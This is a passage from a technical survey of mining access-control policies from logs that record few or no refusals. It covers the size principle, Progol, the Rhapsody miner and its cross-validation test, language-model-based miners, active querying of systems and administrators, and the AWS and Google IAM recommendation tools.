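| 12 distinct users, drawn without repeats | 1,820 |
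| Each permitted user appears with *q* = 0.9 | 10,000 |
| Each permitted user appears with *q* = 0.5 | 16 |
| Each permitted user appears with *q* = 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Technicians have no use for the permission | 1 |

In the last row, the same 12 people would appear under either policy, so the log doesn't favor either. If there is even a 20% chance that this row applies and technicians have no use for the permission, the factor of 1,820 falls to 1/(0.2 + 0.8/1,820), or about 5. It could not rise above 5 even if there were 1,000 technicians and none had an entry, because having no use for the permission would explain all the missing entries.

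The principle gives the right answer for the French technicians, whom the organization wants to refuse, but the wrong one for the American secretaries, whom it wants to allow along with the American engineers. Four American engineers appear in the log. If the draws are independent, these entries favor "American engineers" (8 people) over "American engineers and secretaries" (16 people) by a factor of (16/8)^4 = 16.

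Counting repeated entries as separate draws greatly overstates the evidence. If the 12 French users had made 1,000 requests between them, the factor would be (16/12)^1000, a number with more than 120 digits. But the extra requests come from the same 12 people, so they add almost nothing to the evidence about technicians.

In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) tested whether people reason this way. The size principle comes from Bayesian models of generalization, including one that Tenenbaum and Griffiths published in 2001. People followed it more often when the experimenter made clear that the examples came from the category in question, but they did not follow it consistently. An administrator reading a log doesn't have that assurance about how the entries arose.

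### Modeling how people use their permissions

In 2012, Molloy, Park and Chari published a miner that looks for the roles most likely to have produced the use recorded in a log. An IBM patent by the same three, *Role mining with user attribution using generative models* (Chari, Molloy and Park, 2015), describes how such a miner works. It uses latent Dirichlet allocation, a model from text analysis that treats a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a set of probabilities for words. Here, users replace documents, roles replace topics and permissions replace words.

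The model generates each use of a permission in two steps. It first picks one of the user's roles at random, weighted by each role's share of the user's activity. It then picks a permission according to that role's probabilities. The program searches for roles that explain the log well under this model. It then assigns each user their few most probable roles and each role its few most probable permissions, using cutoffs that keep the result close to the original data.

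A role's probabilities must add up to 1, so the size principle applies. If a role has ten equally likely permissions and the log records 100 uses, adding two unused permissions and making all twelve equally likely makes the log more than 80 million times less likely. But the model can also keep the two permissions in the role and give them probabilities near zero, which barely changes the log's likelihood. It estimates how often people in a role use a permission, which depends on both whether they may use it and whether they need to. The cutoff therefore tends to drop rarely used permissions along with forbidden ones.

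Chari and colleagues partly intend this. They treat an action someone has performed only once as unimportant to that person's role, and one performed every month as important. This is a sensible way to describe what a job involves, but it would drop the emergency account.

A second version of their model links roles to attributes such as department and location. It can suggest roles even for a new employee with no log entries, based on colleagues with similar attributes.

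Xu and Stoller adapted this second version to mine attribute-based rules, but the mined policies had a similarity of less than 0.6 to the originals, even with complete logs. Copying the log would have scored 1. The program tended to produce narrow rules that covered only one project or department. However, Xu and Stoller left out the step that turns probabilities into definite assignments and looked through the top few candidates by hand, so this is weak evidence against the original method.

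### Positive-only learning in Progol

Muggleton, in *Learning from Positive Data*, combines the size principle with a preference for simple rules. Let *g*(*H*) be the generality of a policy *H*, the probability that it allows a randomly chosen request. Let sz(*H*) be its size, which Muggleton defines as minus the logarithm of its prior probability, so that complicated policies start out less likely. After *m* independent draws from the permitted requests, every policy that fits has

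ln P(*H* | log) = *m* ln(1/*g*(*H*)) − sz(*H*) + a constant.

The first term favors narrow policies and grows with the number of examples, while the second favors short policies and does not change with the number of examples. The best policy is therefore short and broad when there are few examples, and it becomes narrower and more detailed as examples accumulate.

The table applies this formula, without the constant, to the five policies for the 48-user organization. It uses the policy sizes from the earlier comparison and assumes that each extra element makes a policy's prior probability ten times lower. Higher scores are better.

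| Policy | Users allowed | Score after 16 requests | Score after 160 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the log | 16 | −5.4 | 152.8 |
| All engineers; French managers and secretaries | 20 | 0.2 | 126.3 |
| All French users; all engineers | 24 | 1.9 | 101.7 |
| Intended policy | 28 | −5.2 | 72.4 |
| Everyone | 48 | −2.3 | −2.3 |

When each of the 16 logged users makes one request, the 24-user policy scores best. When each makes ten, the best policy permits only those 16. That would be the right conclusion if the 160 requests were drawn independently from everyone with the permission, because the other permitted users would almost certainly have appeared by then. But if the 16 are the only people who need the permission, the extra 144 requests are no reason to narrow the policy.

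Muggleton proves that under the formula's assumptions, the expected error after *m* positive examples is at most (2.33 + 2 ln *m*)/*m*. With a mixture of positive and negative examples, the bound is (1.51 + 2 ln *m*)/*m*. After 100 examples, the bounds are about 11.5% and 10.7%, so recording refusals would barely improve the guarantee.

Muggleton's result is consistent with Gold's theorem because the two make different assumptions about where examples come from. Gold's learner must succeed whatever order the examples arrive in, so it can't infer anything from what hasn't appeared yet. Muggleton's learner receives examples drawn at random from the full set of permitted requests, and is given the probabilities of requests and policies in advance. If a kind of request doesn't appear in a large sample, it is then probably forbidden. This inference makes up for the lack of recorded refusals, but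 it depends on random sampling, and the requests in an access log aren't drawn at random.

The theorem also assumes that the target covers at most half of all possible requests. Most real policies probably meet this condition, but the intended policy in the 48-user example, which allows 58%, does not.

Muggleton added the method to Progol, the rule-learning program that Xu and Stoller compared with their miner, and tested it on classifying animals, recognizing illegal chess positions and learning a small English grammar. For the animals and the grammar, Progol needed fewer examples when all of them were positive than when some were negative, but it needed more for the chess positions. In all three tests, a program drew the examples at random, as the theorem requires.

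Progol did less well on Xu and Stoller's access logs, and they got the same results with its positive-only mode switched off.

Xu and Stoller also tried an older Progol score in their miner, and it worked less well than their own rule score. The older score multiplies a policy's prior probability by (1 − *g*)^*m*. This factor shrinks as *g* grows, so it favors smaller policies, although Xu and Stoller write that it favors larger ones. The effect is weak when policies allow a tiny share of all possible requests, which may be one reason for the poor results. For 100 logged requests, a policy that allows 0.1% of possible requests gains a factor of only about 1.1 over one that allows 0.2%, compared with 2^100 under the newer formula.

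## Generalizing from sparse logs and testing the result

Muggleton's formula scores a policy by its length, the share of possible requests it allows and the number of requests in the log. A policy can do well on such overall measures even if it admits a whole group of people who have never made the request. In the 48-user example, the rule "all French users" covers 16 people, 12 of whom appear in the log. The other four are the French technicians, whom the organization wants to refuse. Cotrini Jimenez designed a miner called Rhapsody that rejects rules like this one, and a test that penalizes miners for accepting them.

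### Why confidence prefers the wrong rule

Many miners rank rules by confidence. For an access log, a rule's confidence is the fraction of the requests it allows that the log records as granted.

"All French users" has a confidence of 12/16 = 0.75. "All engineers" covers 12 people, 8 of whom have entries, so its confidence is 8/12 = 0.67. A miner that compares the two will rank the French rule higher, although the organization wants to allow every engineer.

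The two rules differ in who is missing from the log. The four engineers without entries are all American, but four other American engineers have entries. No French technician has an entry, so the log contains no example of anyone like them receiving the permission.

Cotrini Jimenez compared confidence with four other common measures of a rule's quality, and all of them rank the French rule above the engineer rule. One is weighted relative accuracy, which multiplies the share of all requests that a rule covers by how far its confidence exceeds the average. The French rule scores 16/48 × (0.75 − 0.33) = 0.14, and the engineer rule scores 12/48 × (0.67 − 0.33) = 0.08. These measures use only totals for the rule and the log, so they can't show that the missing entries all belong to one group. Two rule-learning programs that rely on them, APRIORI-SD and APRIORI-C, accept the French rule, and would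 do so even if the log recorded that the system had refused all four French technicians.

### Reliability

A *refinement* of a rule is the same rule with extra conditions. For example, "French technicians" is a refinement of "all French users". Cotrini Jimenez calls a rule *overly permissive* if it has a refinement that covers many requests but has low confidence. An administrator sets two thresholds. *T* is the smallest number of requests that counts as many, and *K* is the lowest acceptable confidence.

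The *reliability* of a rule is the lowest confidence among all its refinements that cover at least *T* requests:

Rel_*T*(*r*) = min confidence(*r* and *r*′), over every *r*′ for which "*r* and *r*′" covers at least *T* requests.

The rule's own confidence is one of the values compared to find the minimum, so a rule that covers at least *T* requests has a reliability of at least *K* exactly when its confidence is at least *K* and it is not overly permissive.

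The smallest group in the 48-user example has four members, so Cotrini Jimenez sets *T* = 4.

| Rule | Group | Users | Users with entries | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All French users | Whole group | 16 | 12 | 0.75 |
| | Engineers | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| | Managers | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| | Secretaries | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| | Technicians | 4 | 0 | 0.00 |
| All engineers | Whole group | 12 | 8 | 0.67 |
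| | French | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| | American | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |

The French rule has a reliability of 0.0 and the engineer rule has a reliability of 0.5, which reverses their order.

### The three stages of Rhapsody

Rhapsody starts by listing every rule that covers at least *T* requests. For each rule, it counts the requests the rule allows and how many of those are logged grants. The example has 14 rules with at least one condition: two about country, four about job and eight that combine the two. All 14 pass because each covers at least four users.

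In the second stage, Rhapsody discards every rule with a reliability below *K* and every rule that would allow a request the system refused. Cotrini Jimenez sets *K* = 0.3 here. "All managers" has a confidence of 0.33, which is high enough, but no American manager has received the permission, so its reliability is zero. "All secretaries" fails because of the American secretaries, and "all French users" because of the French technicians. Five rules remain:

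- All engineers
- French engineers
- American engineers
- French managers
- French secretaries

The third stage removes a rule if a shorter one allows exactly the same requests. None of the five rules has a shorter equivalent. Cotrini Jimenez gives the example of a company whose programmers are all Italian, where "all programmers" would replace "all Italian programmers". The shorter rule makes the policy easier to read, but it also gives access to any programmer later hired from another country, and the log contains no evidence that such access is permitted.

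Rhapsody provably returns every rule that meets these conditions and no others. An optional last step selects rules by weighted relative accuracy until they cover all the logged grants. In the example, this step can drop the separate rules for French and American engineers, leaving the 20-user policy from the earlier tables.

This thoroughness takes a lot of computation because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Amazon's logs have fewer than 15 attributes, and Rhapsody could process each data set in Cotrini Jimenez's experiments within 24 hours.

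### What the thresholds assume about missing entries

*K* is in effect a guess about the exercise probability *q*, the chance that someone with the permission uses it during the logged period. If everyone in a large group has the permission, a fraction of about *q* will have log entries for using it. Rhapsody can therefore accept the group if *q* is above *K*, but treats it as forbidden if *q* is below *K*.

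At *K* = 0, missing entries never count against a rule, and only a recorded refusal can eliminate it. If the log contains no refusals, even the rule that allows everyone survives. At the other extreme, with *K* = 1 and *T* = 1, a single missing entry is enough to reject a rule, as under the closed-world assumption.

Small changes to either threshold can change the mined policy considerably.

| *T* | *K* | Who Rhapsody allows | Users |
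|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | All engineers; French managers and secretaries | 20 |
| 5 | 0.3 | All French users; all engineers | 24 |
| 4 | 0.6 | French engineers, managers and secretaries | 12 |

With *T* = 5, Rhapsody no longer checks the French technicians, because there are only four of them. The reliability of the French rule rises from 0 to 0.75, and Rhapsody accepts the rule. With *K* = 0.6, it rejects the rule for engineers because only half the American engineers have entries. It then refuses even the four engineers whose grants are in the log.

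A low *T* can also make Rhapsody reject correct rules. Suppose ten people have a permission and each has a 30% chance of using it. The chance that none of them has a log entry is 0.7^10, or about 3%. A correct rule with 100 subgroups like this would have about three with no entries, and Rhapsody would reject the whole rule. Adding attributes creates more subgroups and makes such rejections more likely. Raising *T* prevents some of them but also allows rules that include larger unsupported groups.

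In Cotrini Jimenez's experiments, the best *K* was close to the share of all possible requests that the log records as granted, and the best *T* was about 1% of all possible requests. If that share is 5%, *K* is about 0.05, and a group of 1,000 can qualify once 50 of its members have entries. In effect, a group can qualify only if it uses the permission at least as often as people use permissions on average. A rarely needed permission, such as the hospital's emergency account, will usually fail this test even if every doctor has it.

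Cotrini Jimenez recommends trying several values and keeping those whose policies generalize best in a test. The choice of test therefore affects how Rhapsody treats missing entries.

### Why an ordinary test approves the bad rule

The standard test for a program that learns from data is cross-validation. Researchers hide part of the log, mine a policy from the rest and check it against the hidden part. The true positive rate is the share of hidden grants that the policy allows, and the false positive rate is the share of hidden refusals that it allows.

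Cotrini Jimenez applies this test to a classification-tree algorithm, which learns by repeatedly splitting users into groups. The policy it learns from part of the 48-user log allows all French users and all engineers. This policy gets a perfect score because it allows every hidden grant and none of the hidden refusals. Rhapsody's 20-user policy would also get a perfect score. The two policies differ only on the French technicians, who aren't in the log and so can't be in its hidden part.

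The test is even weaker if the log contains only grants, because a policy that allows everyone then has a true positive rate of 100%, and there are no refusals from which to calculate a false positive rate.

### Adding unlogged requests to the test

Universal cross-validation, Cotrini Jimenez's alternative, also hides part of the log but then counts everything the policy would allow, including requests that nobody has made. Let *P* be the set of requests the policy allows, *A*_test the hidden grants and *Tr* all the log entries that the miner saw. Then

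precision = |*P* ∩ *A*_test| / |*P* \ *Tr*|.

The denominator is the number of requests that the policy allows beyond those the miner saw. An unlogged grant adds to the denominator but not to the numerator, so it lowers precision. The test combines precision with the true positive rate (TPR) in the *F1 score*:

F1 = 2 × TPR × precision / (TPR + precision).

A miner can't do well by copying the log entries it was given, because the copy would allow none of the hidden grants, giving a true positive rate of zero.

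For example, suppose the test hides four of the 16 grants in the 48-user log, one each for a French engineer, a French manager, a French secretary and an American engineer. The miner receives the other 12. All four policies in the table allow the hidden grants, so each policy has a true positive rate of 100%.

| Policy | Users allowed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the 16 logged users | 16 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
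| All engineers; French managers and secretaries | 20 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| All French users; all engineers | 24 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Intended policy | 28 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 0.40 |

The test now ranks Rhapsody's policy above the one that admits the French technicians. But it ranks the intended policy last, even though that policy makes no mistakes.

### Penalizing correct grants

This happens because every unlogged grant lowers a policy's precision, even when the grant is correct. The intended policy allows eight American secretaries and four American engineers who have no log entries, and all 12 grants lower its precision.

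Cotrini Jimenez argues for penalizing unsupported grants, even correct ones, when discussing *uncertain rules*. These rules, such as "American secretaries" and "French technicians", cover a significant number of requests, none of which are in the log.

This is a reasonable defense of the penalty for the secretaries, but it doesn't cover the American engineers. Rhapsody admits half of them because the other half have entries, yet precision penalizes those four grants as much as the grants to the French technicians. A test that followed Cotrini Jimenez's argument more closely would penalize only grants to groups without evidence.

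The penalty is fair on average if every permitted request has the same exercise probability *q*. Suppose the test hides a fifth of the log. A permitted request then has a probability of 0.2*q* of being among the hidden grants and 0.8*q* of being among the entries the miner saw. The expected precision is approximately

(share of the policy's new grants that are correct) × 0.2*q* / (1 − 0.8*q*),

where a new grant is one that the miner did not see in the log. The second factor is the same for every policy, so a policy whose new grants are more often correct should get a higher precision. But this is the "selected completely at random" assumption from positive-unlabeled learning, which access logs violate.

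The formula also shows that a low score doesn't mean most of a policy's grants are wrong. Even a perfect policy has an expected precision of only about 0.17 if *q* is 0.5, and about 0.02 if *q* is 0.1. Researchers can still use the score to compare policies mined from the same log.

Cotrini Jimenez also suggests giving more weight to requests for critical permissions. This would penalize doubtful grants more heavily when they could do more harm, but somebody would have to decide the weights.

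### Tests on the Amazon and ETH Zurich logs

Cotrini Jimenez compared Rhapsody with four other miners, including Xu and Stoller's, on 11 data sets from the two Amazon logs, on the log of ETH Zurich's computer lab, and on five artificial logs. Each test used 80% of the log for mining and hid the other 20%, and each result is an average over five runs. Each miner ran with the settings that gave it the best F1 score while keeping its false positive rate below 5%.

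Rhapsody had a true positive rate above 80% in most cases, with a false positive rate close to zero. Xu and Stoller's miner had an F1 score of zero in most cases and timed out on the ETH log. They designed it for logs that contain a large share of the permitted requests, but these logs were much sparser.

The artificial logs show most clearly what reliability contributes. In each, the organization lets everyone except one group of users do everything. To keep its false positive rate below 5%, APRIORI-SD had to refuse more than 60% of the hidden grants, while Rhapsody allowed nearly all of them.

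Other miners generalized better than Xu and Stoller's but produced long policies. On the first Amazon log, a rule learner called CN2 produced policies at least twice as long as Rhapsody's, and classification trees produced policies ten times as long as Rhapsody's.

The false positive rates are weak evidence because the logs contain so few refusals. A test that hides a fifth of the ETH log would include at most about five refusals, which is little evidence about the students who never asked for access. Nobody had a complete list of the permissions Amazon or ETH intended, so the tests can't show how many of the permissions Rhapsody granted beyond those in the logs were correct.

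Cotrini Jimenez also used the two kinds of cross-validation to choose each miner's settings. Universal cross-validation led to an F1 score at least as high as the other kind did in 80% of cases, and the improvement was usually 30% or more. However, F1 includes the new precision measure, which universal cross-validation already uses to choose settings, so the comparison favors it.

### Unicorn

Rhapsody works only for attribute-based rules. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues, 2019) introduced Unicorn, a method for building miners for many policy languages. The designer describes the language in formal logic and supplies a formula that scores policies. In the experiments, the score was the number of requests on which the policy and the input disagreed, plus a penalty for complexity. The resulting miner starts with random probabilities for each part of a policy and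 repeatedly adjusts them to favor policies with better scores. It becomes more selective gradually, round by round, so that it doesn't settle too early on a mediocre policy.

An attribute-based miner built this way was tested on four data sets from Amazon, whose logs contained about 7% of all possible requests, and scored with universal cross-validation. The mined policies correctly allowed at least 40% of future requests on every data set and 80% on some, with false positive rates below 5%. The "future" requests were entries held out from the same logs, so the test didn't cover changes such as new staff or new projects.

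Unicorn's true positive rates were within 5% of Rhapsody's, so Rhapsody can't have done much better on the hardest log. Its policies were much simpler and had higher precision. When Cotrini and colleagues gave miners for other policy languages complete tables of permissions instead of sparse logs, the true positive rates were mostly above 80%. They attribute the lower rates on the Amazon data to the sparseness of the logs.

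They estimate that the mined policies save an administrator at least 40% of the work. On the hardest log, though, the policy would refuse up to 60% of legitimate requests until somebody intervened. They say the administrator must decide how to handle groups that barely appear in the log.

### Miners from 2025 and 2026

Rhapsody is from 2018 and Unicorn is from 2019. Several newer miners use language models, but their tests often leave out the problem of unlogged requests.

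In *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, More and Sural (2025) asked ChatGPT and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 to infer rules from artificial data. The best results came from an input that labeled every possible request as permitted or denied. Such an input leaves no requests unlogged, so the task is to summarize a known policy.

When the Gemini models were given only a list of who could access each resource, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on two of five test cases, as did the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may have been because the list put users' attributes in a separate place from their permissions, rather than because it left out explicit denials. A full table with the same separation also caused problems, even though it included the denials. The permission lists were also complete, so anyone missing from a list was forbidden.

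Accuracy became erratic as the tables grew. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 1.00 on a table of 1,000 requests, 0.23 on one of 4,000 and 0.85 on one of 5,000. More and Sural measured precision against the known policy, so at 0.23, more than three quarters of the requests Gemini allowed were forbidden.

Kumar and colleagues treat the log as the *de facto* policy. Their system, LANTERN, mines rules from it with an improved version of Xu and Stoller's algorithm. A language model writes code to read the organization's files and later explains the mined rules in plain English. In a comparison, a language model that mined the log directly became unreliable beyond about 500 entries and produced no rules from 5,000.

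The LANTERN paper reports that its policies covered 100% of the permissions with about 600 to 800 log entries on its main artificial data. A policy that allows every request would also have 100% coverage. The number of rules fell as coverage reached 100%, which the paper interprets as a sign of concise policies. Rules that had become too broad could produce the same pattern, and coverage can't distinguish the two explanations. The paper acknowledges that its logs were clean and that incomplete ones might give different results.

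In October 2026 the same three researchers, Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, tested directly for wrong grants in *Generation, Not Selection*. They had Claude Opus 5 propose rules based partly on the meaning of attribute names. For instance, it might generate a rule that lets contractors use a sandbox, an isolated test environment, even if the log has few examples of this. A filter removed every proposed rule that would allow a request recorded as denied. A conventional algorithm then looked for a small set of the remaining rules that covered all the logged grants.

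The experiment compared the model's proposals with those of formal concept analysis, which takes small groups of permitted requests and turns the attributes they share into candidate rules. The test data came from two artificial organizations with nine rules each. Every log had 2,000 permitted and 600 denied requests, and a fifth of each log was held out for testing.

| Organization | Source of proposed rules | Hidden grants allowed | Hidden denials wrongly allowed |
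|---|---|---|---|
| General IT | Formal concept analysis | 98.8% | 4.8% |
| | Language model | 99.4% | 0.3% |
| | Both | 99.8% | 1.3% |
| Financial services | Formal concept analysis | 99.5% | 1.3% |
| | Language model | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| | Both | 100.0% | 0.2% |

The filter guarantees that the final policy allows no recorded denial, however bad the proposals are. Kumar and colleagues point out that an overly general rule can still allow a forbidden request that isn't in the log. In one run, a true rule and a broader one covered the same 54 permitted requests, so nothing in the log distinguished them. The miner selected the broader rule, which wrongly allowed one of the hidden denials. "All French users" is such a rule, since it covers the same logged grants as a rule that leaves out the technicians.

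The method depends heavily on recorded denials. In the first round, 53% of the model's proposals would have allowed at least one request that the log recorded as denied. After the researchers showed the model its errors, the share fell to 27%. With a log of only grants, the filter would have no denials to check against, and all of these proposals would pass. Denials made up 23% of the entries in these artificial logs, compared with less than 5% in the real logs that Cotrini Jimenez examined.

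The names give the language model information that Rhapsody doesn't use. In one run for the IT organization, the model recovered 100% of the true rules with the names and 33% when codes replaced them. In the financial organization, where the log had more examples of each rule, the change made no difference. General knowledge about jobs may help with rare rules, but it can't reveal an organization's unusual choices. In the 48-user example, it might suggest that American secretaries need the same access as French ones, but it gives little reason to expect the company to treat French managers and French technicians differently.

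A miner could also leave groups like the French technicians undecided. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati studied systems in which mined rules decide the requests they cover and a trained classifier decides the rest. Such a system needs both permit rules and deny rules, with no default for requests that match neither. One obvious way to build the rule set is to rank candidate rules of both kinds and keep the best. With the two most common ranking methods, all 24 rule sets they tested contained only deny rules and so denied every request they covered, because the permit rules had far fewer supporting examples.

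They also found that researchers need to report wrong grants and wrong denials separately. They compared five ways of selecting rules with using the classifier alone, on a policy from a real document-management case study. Four of the five did better than the classifier on one type of error and worse on the other, so measuring only one type could have made them look either better or worse overall.

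## Finding out about requests nobody has made

A longer log won't help a miner decide about the French technicians if they never ask for the permission. To get other information, an organization can record refusals, send test requests to the system, ask an administrator, or run a policy on trial and watch what people do. Some of these sources reveal only the implemented policy, but the organization usually wants to know the intended one.

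### What a refusal reveals

Recording refusals takes little extra work, since the system has already made the decision. In the 48-user example, 16 policies based on country and job fit the logged grants. The refusals in the full log all went to American managers and technicians. If those refusals were correct, only four of the 16 policies remain. These differ on French technicians and American secretaries, the two groups with no entries in the full log.

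Refusals can also be wrong, as they were at first for the four American engineers who complained. If the administrator had not added exceptions for them, Rhapsody would have discarded the correct rule, "all engineers", because of those refusals.

Cotrini Jimenez attributes the few refusals in real logs mostly to human error. This is plausible but hard to check, because log entries don't record why somebody made a request.

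Refusals would reveal little about abuse even if that explanation were wrong. Cotrini Jimenez defines privilege abuse as using a permission that the system grants but the organization's policy forbids, so every case appears in the log as a successful request. Refusals show only failed attempts, and an insider who knows which records will open doesn't need to try the others.

### Kinds of question

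A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for informative requests. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies several kinds of question about an unknown set, four of which are useful for access policies.

| Query | Access-control version | What a "no" comes with |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | May this user open this file? | Nothing more |
| Subset | May everyone covered by this rule open the file? | Someone the rule wrongly allows |
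| Superset | Does this rule cover everyone who may open the file? | Someone the rule wrongly refuses |
| Equivalence | Is this policy exactly right? | A mistake of either kind |

The kind of question asked can greatly affect how many questions are needed. Suppose an organization has 10,000 users and at most one suspended account. Asking about users individually could take 10,000 membership queries, because each "yes" clears only one person. A single subset query, "may everyone do this?", is enough if whoever answers can name the suspended user. Angluin proves general results of this kind, in which some types of query need nearly as many questions as there are candidates and another type needs only one.

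An administrator can answer a membership query about a colleague but may not be able to answer an equivalence query, which asks whether a whole policy is right. Angluin suggests replacing the equivalence query with a test on random examples. If a policy were wrong on more than 1% of requests, the chance that 300 random requests would reveal no mistake would be less than 0.99^300, or about 5%. This test would probably miss an error that affects only the hospital's emergency account.

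### Asking the system

*Learning Relationship-Based Access Control Policies from Black-Box Systems* (Iyer and Masoumzadeh, 2022) describes a program that learns a policy by sending requests to a running system. The rules it learns are chains of relationships. For example, a doctor may open a record if the doctor treats the patient who owns it. For each chain the learner tests, another component finds a user and a record connected by that chain and submits a request to see whether the system grants access.

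The system's answer can be ambiguous because two people may be connected in several ways. In the paper's example, Daniel, a nurse, assists Eve, who treats Bob, and this chain lets Daniel open Bob's record. Daniel also assists Carol, who assists Bob. If the program uses Daniel to test the chain through Carol, the system allows the request because of the chain through Eve, and the program may learn a false rule. A refusal is conclusive because the system refuses a request only if no chain gives access. The program corrects false rules later by comparing its whole policy with the system's decisions.

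Iyer and Masoumzadeh tested the program on a simulated health-records system and on Elgg, an open-source social network. To learn the policies, the program submitted about 41,000 of 240,000 possible requests (17%) to the health-records system and 16,000 of 235,000 (7%) to Elgg. These counts exclude the final comparison, which covered every possible request. In a separate test on the health-records system, the comparison used only a random sample of requests. Accuracy was about 99% when the sample contained 40% of all requests and about 50% when it contained 1%.

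The program learned the health-records policy exactly but missed one Elgg rule, which requires a user to be friends with both the author of a post and the author of a comment. Its rule language could not express two conditions at once. Asking more questions, like collecting more passive logs, does not help if the rule language cannot express the right policy.

Such queries have practical drawbacks. The program must be able to make requests on behalf of every user, and a test request to delete a file may delete it. The queries can also distort the usage record. Google Cloud lets a program check which permissions it has, and its *Overview of role recommendations* says that each permission checked this way counts as used. A program that regularly checks its own permissions could therefore make all of them look necessary.

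The more basic limitation is that the system can report only its implemented policy. Iyer (2023) warns in *Mining And Black-Box Learning Of Relationship-Based Access Control Policies* that this policy might not conform to the documented one. In the 48-user example, the system would allow a French technician and refuse an American secretary, although the organization wants the opposite in both cases. A miner that combined these answers with the log would produce the 24-user policy, "all French users; all engineers", which is wrong about both missing groups.

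Querying the system can still recover a lost policy before a migration, or show where the system differs from what the organization wants. Somebody then has to decide which of the two to change.

### Asking a person

An administrator who knows what the organization wants could settle the 48-user example by answering that American secretaries may have the permission and French technicians may not. Together with the logged grants and refusals, these answers give the 28-user intended policy. Two answers are enough because the policy treats everyone with the same country and job alike. If it could make exceptions for individuals, the administrator might have to consider all 32 users without a logged grant.

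Zhang and Fong (2024), in *Quantifying Policy Administration Cost in an Active Learning Framework*, count how many such decisions an administrator has to make as an organization grows. They consider *n* devices, any of which may try to use any other in *k* ways. Deciding every case separately takes *kn*² decisions. The alternative is to assume that each new device behaves like one the administrator already knows, and to ask only enough questions to find out which. If there are *m* kinds of device, this takes at most

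*k* + (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1) decisions.

With 1,000 devices of 10 kinds and three ways to use each, the number of decisions falls from 3 million to at most 8,994. The assumption fails whenever a new kind of device arrives, and the policy is then wrong until somebody corrects it. Zhang and Fong's upper bound on the total number of errors is 53,757 in this example. The errors stop once every kind has appeared, which takes about 29 devices on average if all 10 kinds are equally common. A kind that makes up one device in 1,000 would take about 1,000 arrivals to appear.

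The model assumes that after each release of the policy, the administrator learns about every error through complaints, expert review or experience. That is optimistic for access granted by mistake, which people rarely report. The reduction in decisions therefore depends partly on auditing work that the model does not count.

People also make mistakes when they state a policy. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested this with five public policies that had both a written description and exact rules. One of the researchers turned explicit restrictions in the text, such as "only managers may approve", into rules for denying requests. Of these 23 rules, 16 would have denied something that the policy permits. Three language models did the same task, and 63 of their 109 rules had this fault. It usually occurred because a restriction in one section of the text didn't mention permissions granted elsewhere.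 Without a check, the rules would have blocked 16% to 78% of what the policies permit.

This experiment tested how well people and models interpret documents and didn't ask administrators what they want. But an administrator who answers "only managers" may likewise be thinking of one rule and forgetting another. A program can catch some of these mistakes by showing the administrator who else has used the permission and asking whether those people should lose it.

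The administrator's time is limited, so it makes sense for the program to ask first about requests where a wrong guess would be most harmful. In the earlier cost example, a wrong grant costs $2,000 a year, while a wrong denial costs $100 for a routine request and $100,000 a year for the emergency account. If each request has a 50% chance of being permitted, the cheaper guess is to deny the routine request, at an expected cost of $50, and to grant the emergency one, at an expected cost of $1,000. The program should therefore ask about the emergency account first.

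### Running a policy on trial

SELinux and AppArmor are Linux security systems that restrict what programs may do. SELinux's permissive mode and AppArmor's complain mode let a program take actions that the policy doesn't allow, and log each one. Even in complain mode, AppArmor still blocks anything that a policy explicitly denies. Tools for both systems can turn these log entries into new rules, which an administrator should review before applying them.

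A trial reveals which actions the policy would have blocked, without interrupting anyone's work. It reveals much less about permissions the policy shouldn't grant, because an action the policy allows produces no warning. It also can't reveal a need that doesn't arise during the trial.

The main drawback is weaker protection. If an attacker takes over a program during the trial, the system allows the attack and logs the attacker's actions beside legitimate ones. An administrator who approves the whole list then adds those actions to the policy. An organization that already has a policy can avoid this by continuing to enforce it while recording what the new policy would have refused. However, the log still won't show what people refused by the old policy would do with access.

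### Cloud tools that propose tighter policies

Amazon and Google both offer tools that suggest narrower permissions based on recent use. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, Amazon's tool examines up to 90 days of logs and drafts a policy from the actions that a user or role performed. A person can then add or remove permissions and specify which resources the policy covers. The documentation does not mention predicting permissions that the user might need later.

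The tool has several stated limitations. For some services it reports only that someone used the service, and a person must fill in the actions. It also can't identify "data events", such as reading a file in Amazon's S3 storage. If Emma, the instructor in the earlier example, kept her students' work there, the draft would omit her assistants' reading and writing, and she would have to add both by hand. Amazon's logs also don't track one sensitive permission, which lets a user assign a role to a cloud service, so the draft omits it even if the user needs it.

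AWS recommends choosing the shortest possible period so that the tool finishes sooner, and *Generating a policy based on access activity* uses seven days in its example. AWS also limits each draft to 100,000 log files and 25 gigabytes of data, according to *IAM Access Analyzer quotas*, so a busy organization may be unable to use the full 90 days. Short periods miss many legitimate permissions, as the table shows for needs that arise at random times.

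| Average need for the permission | Chance of appearing in 7 days | Chance of appearing in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 21% | 95% |
| Once a year | 2% | 22% |
| Once in ten years | 0.2% | 2% |

Google's IAM recommender compares the permissions someone has with those they used in the last 90 days. It then suggests removing a role or replacing it with a narrower one. By default it waits for 90 days of data before recommending anything. An administrator can reduce the wait to 60 or 30 days for some roles, but the recommendations may be less accurate. Google Cloud gives the example of a user, Anita, whose role on a new project came with more than 2,000 permissions because the administrator didn't understand what she needed.

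Google Cloud's documentation, unlike Amazon's, describes a machine-learning model that predicts which unused permissions someone is likely to need. The model learns which permissions people tend to use together. If many users need A, B and C for the same task, someone who has used only A and B may keep C. The model also uses information about which permissions Google groups into standard roles and which have names with similar meanings.

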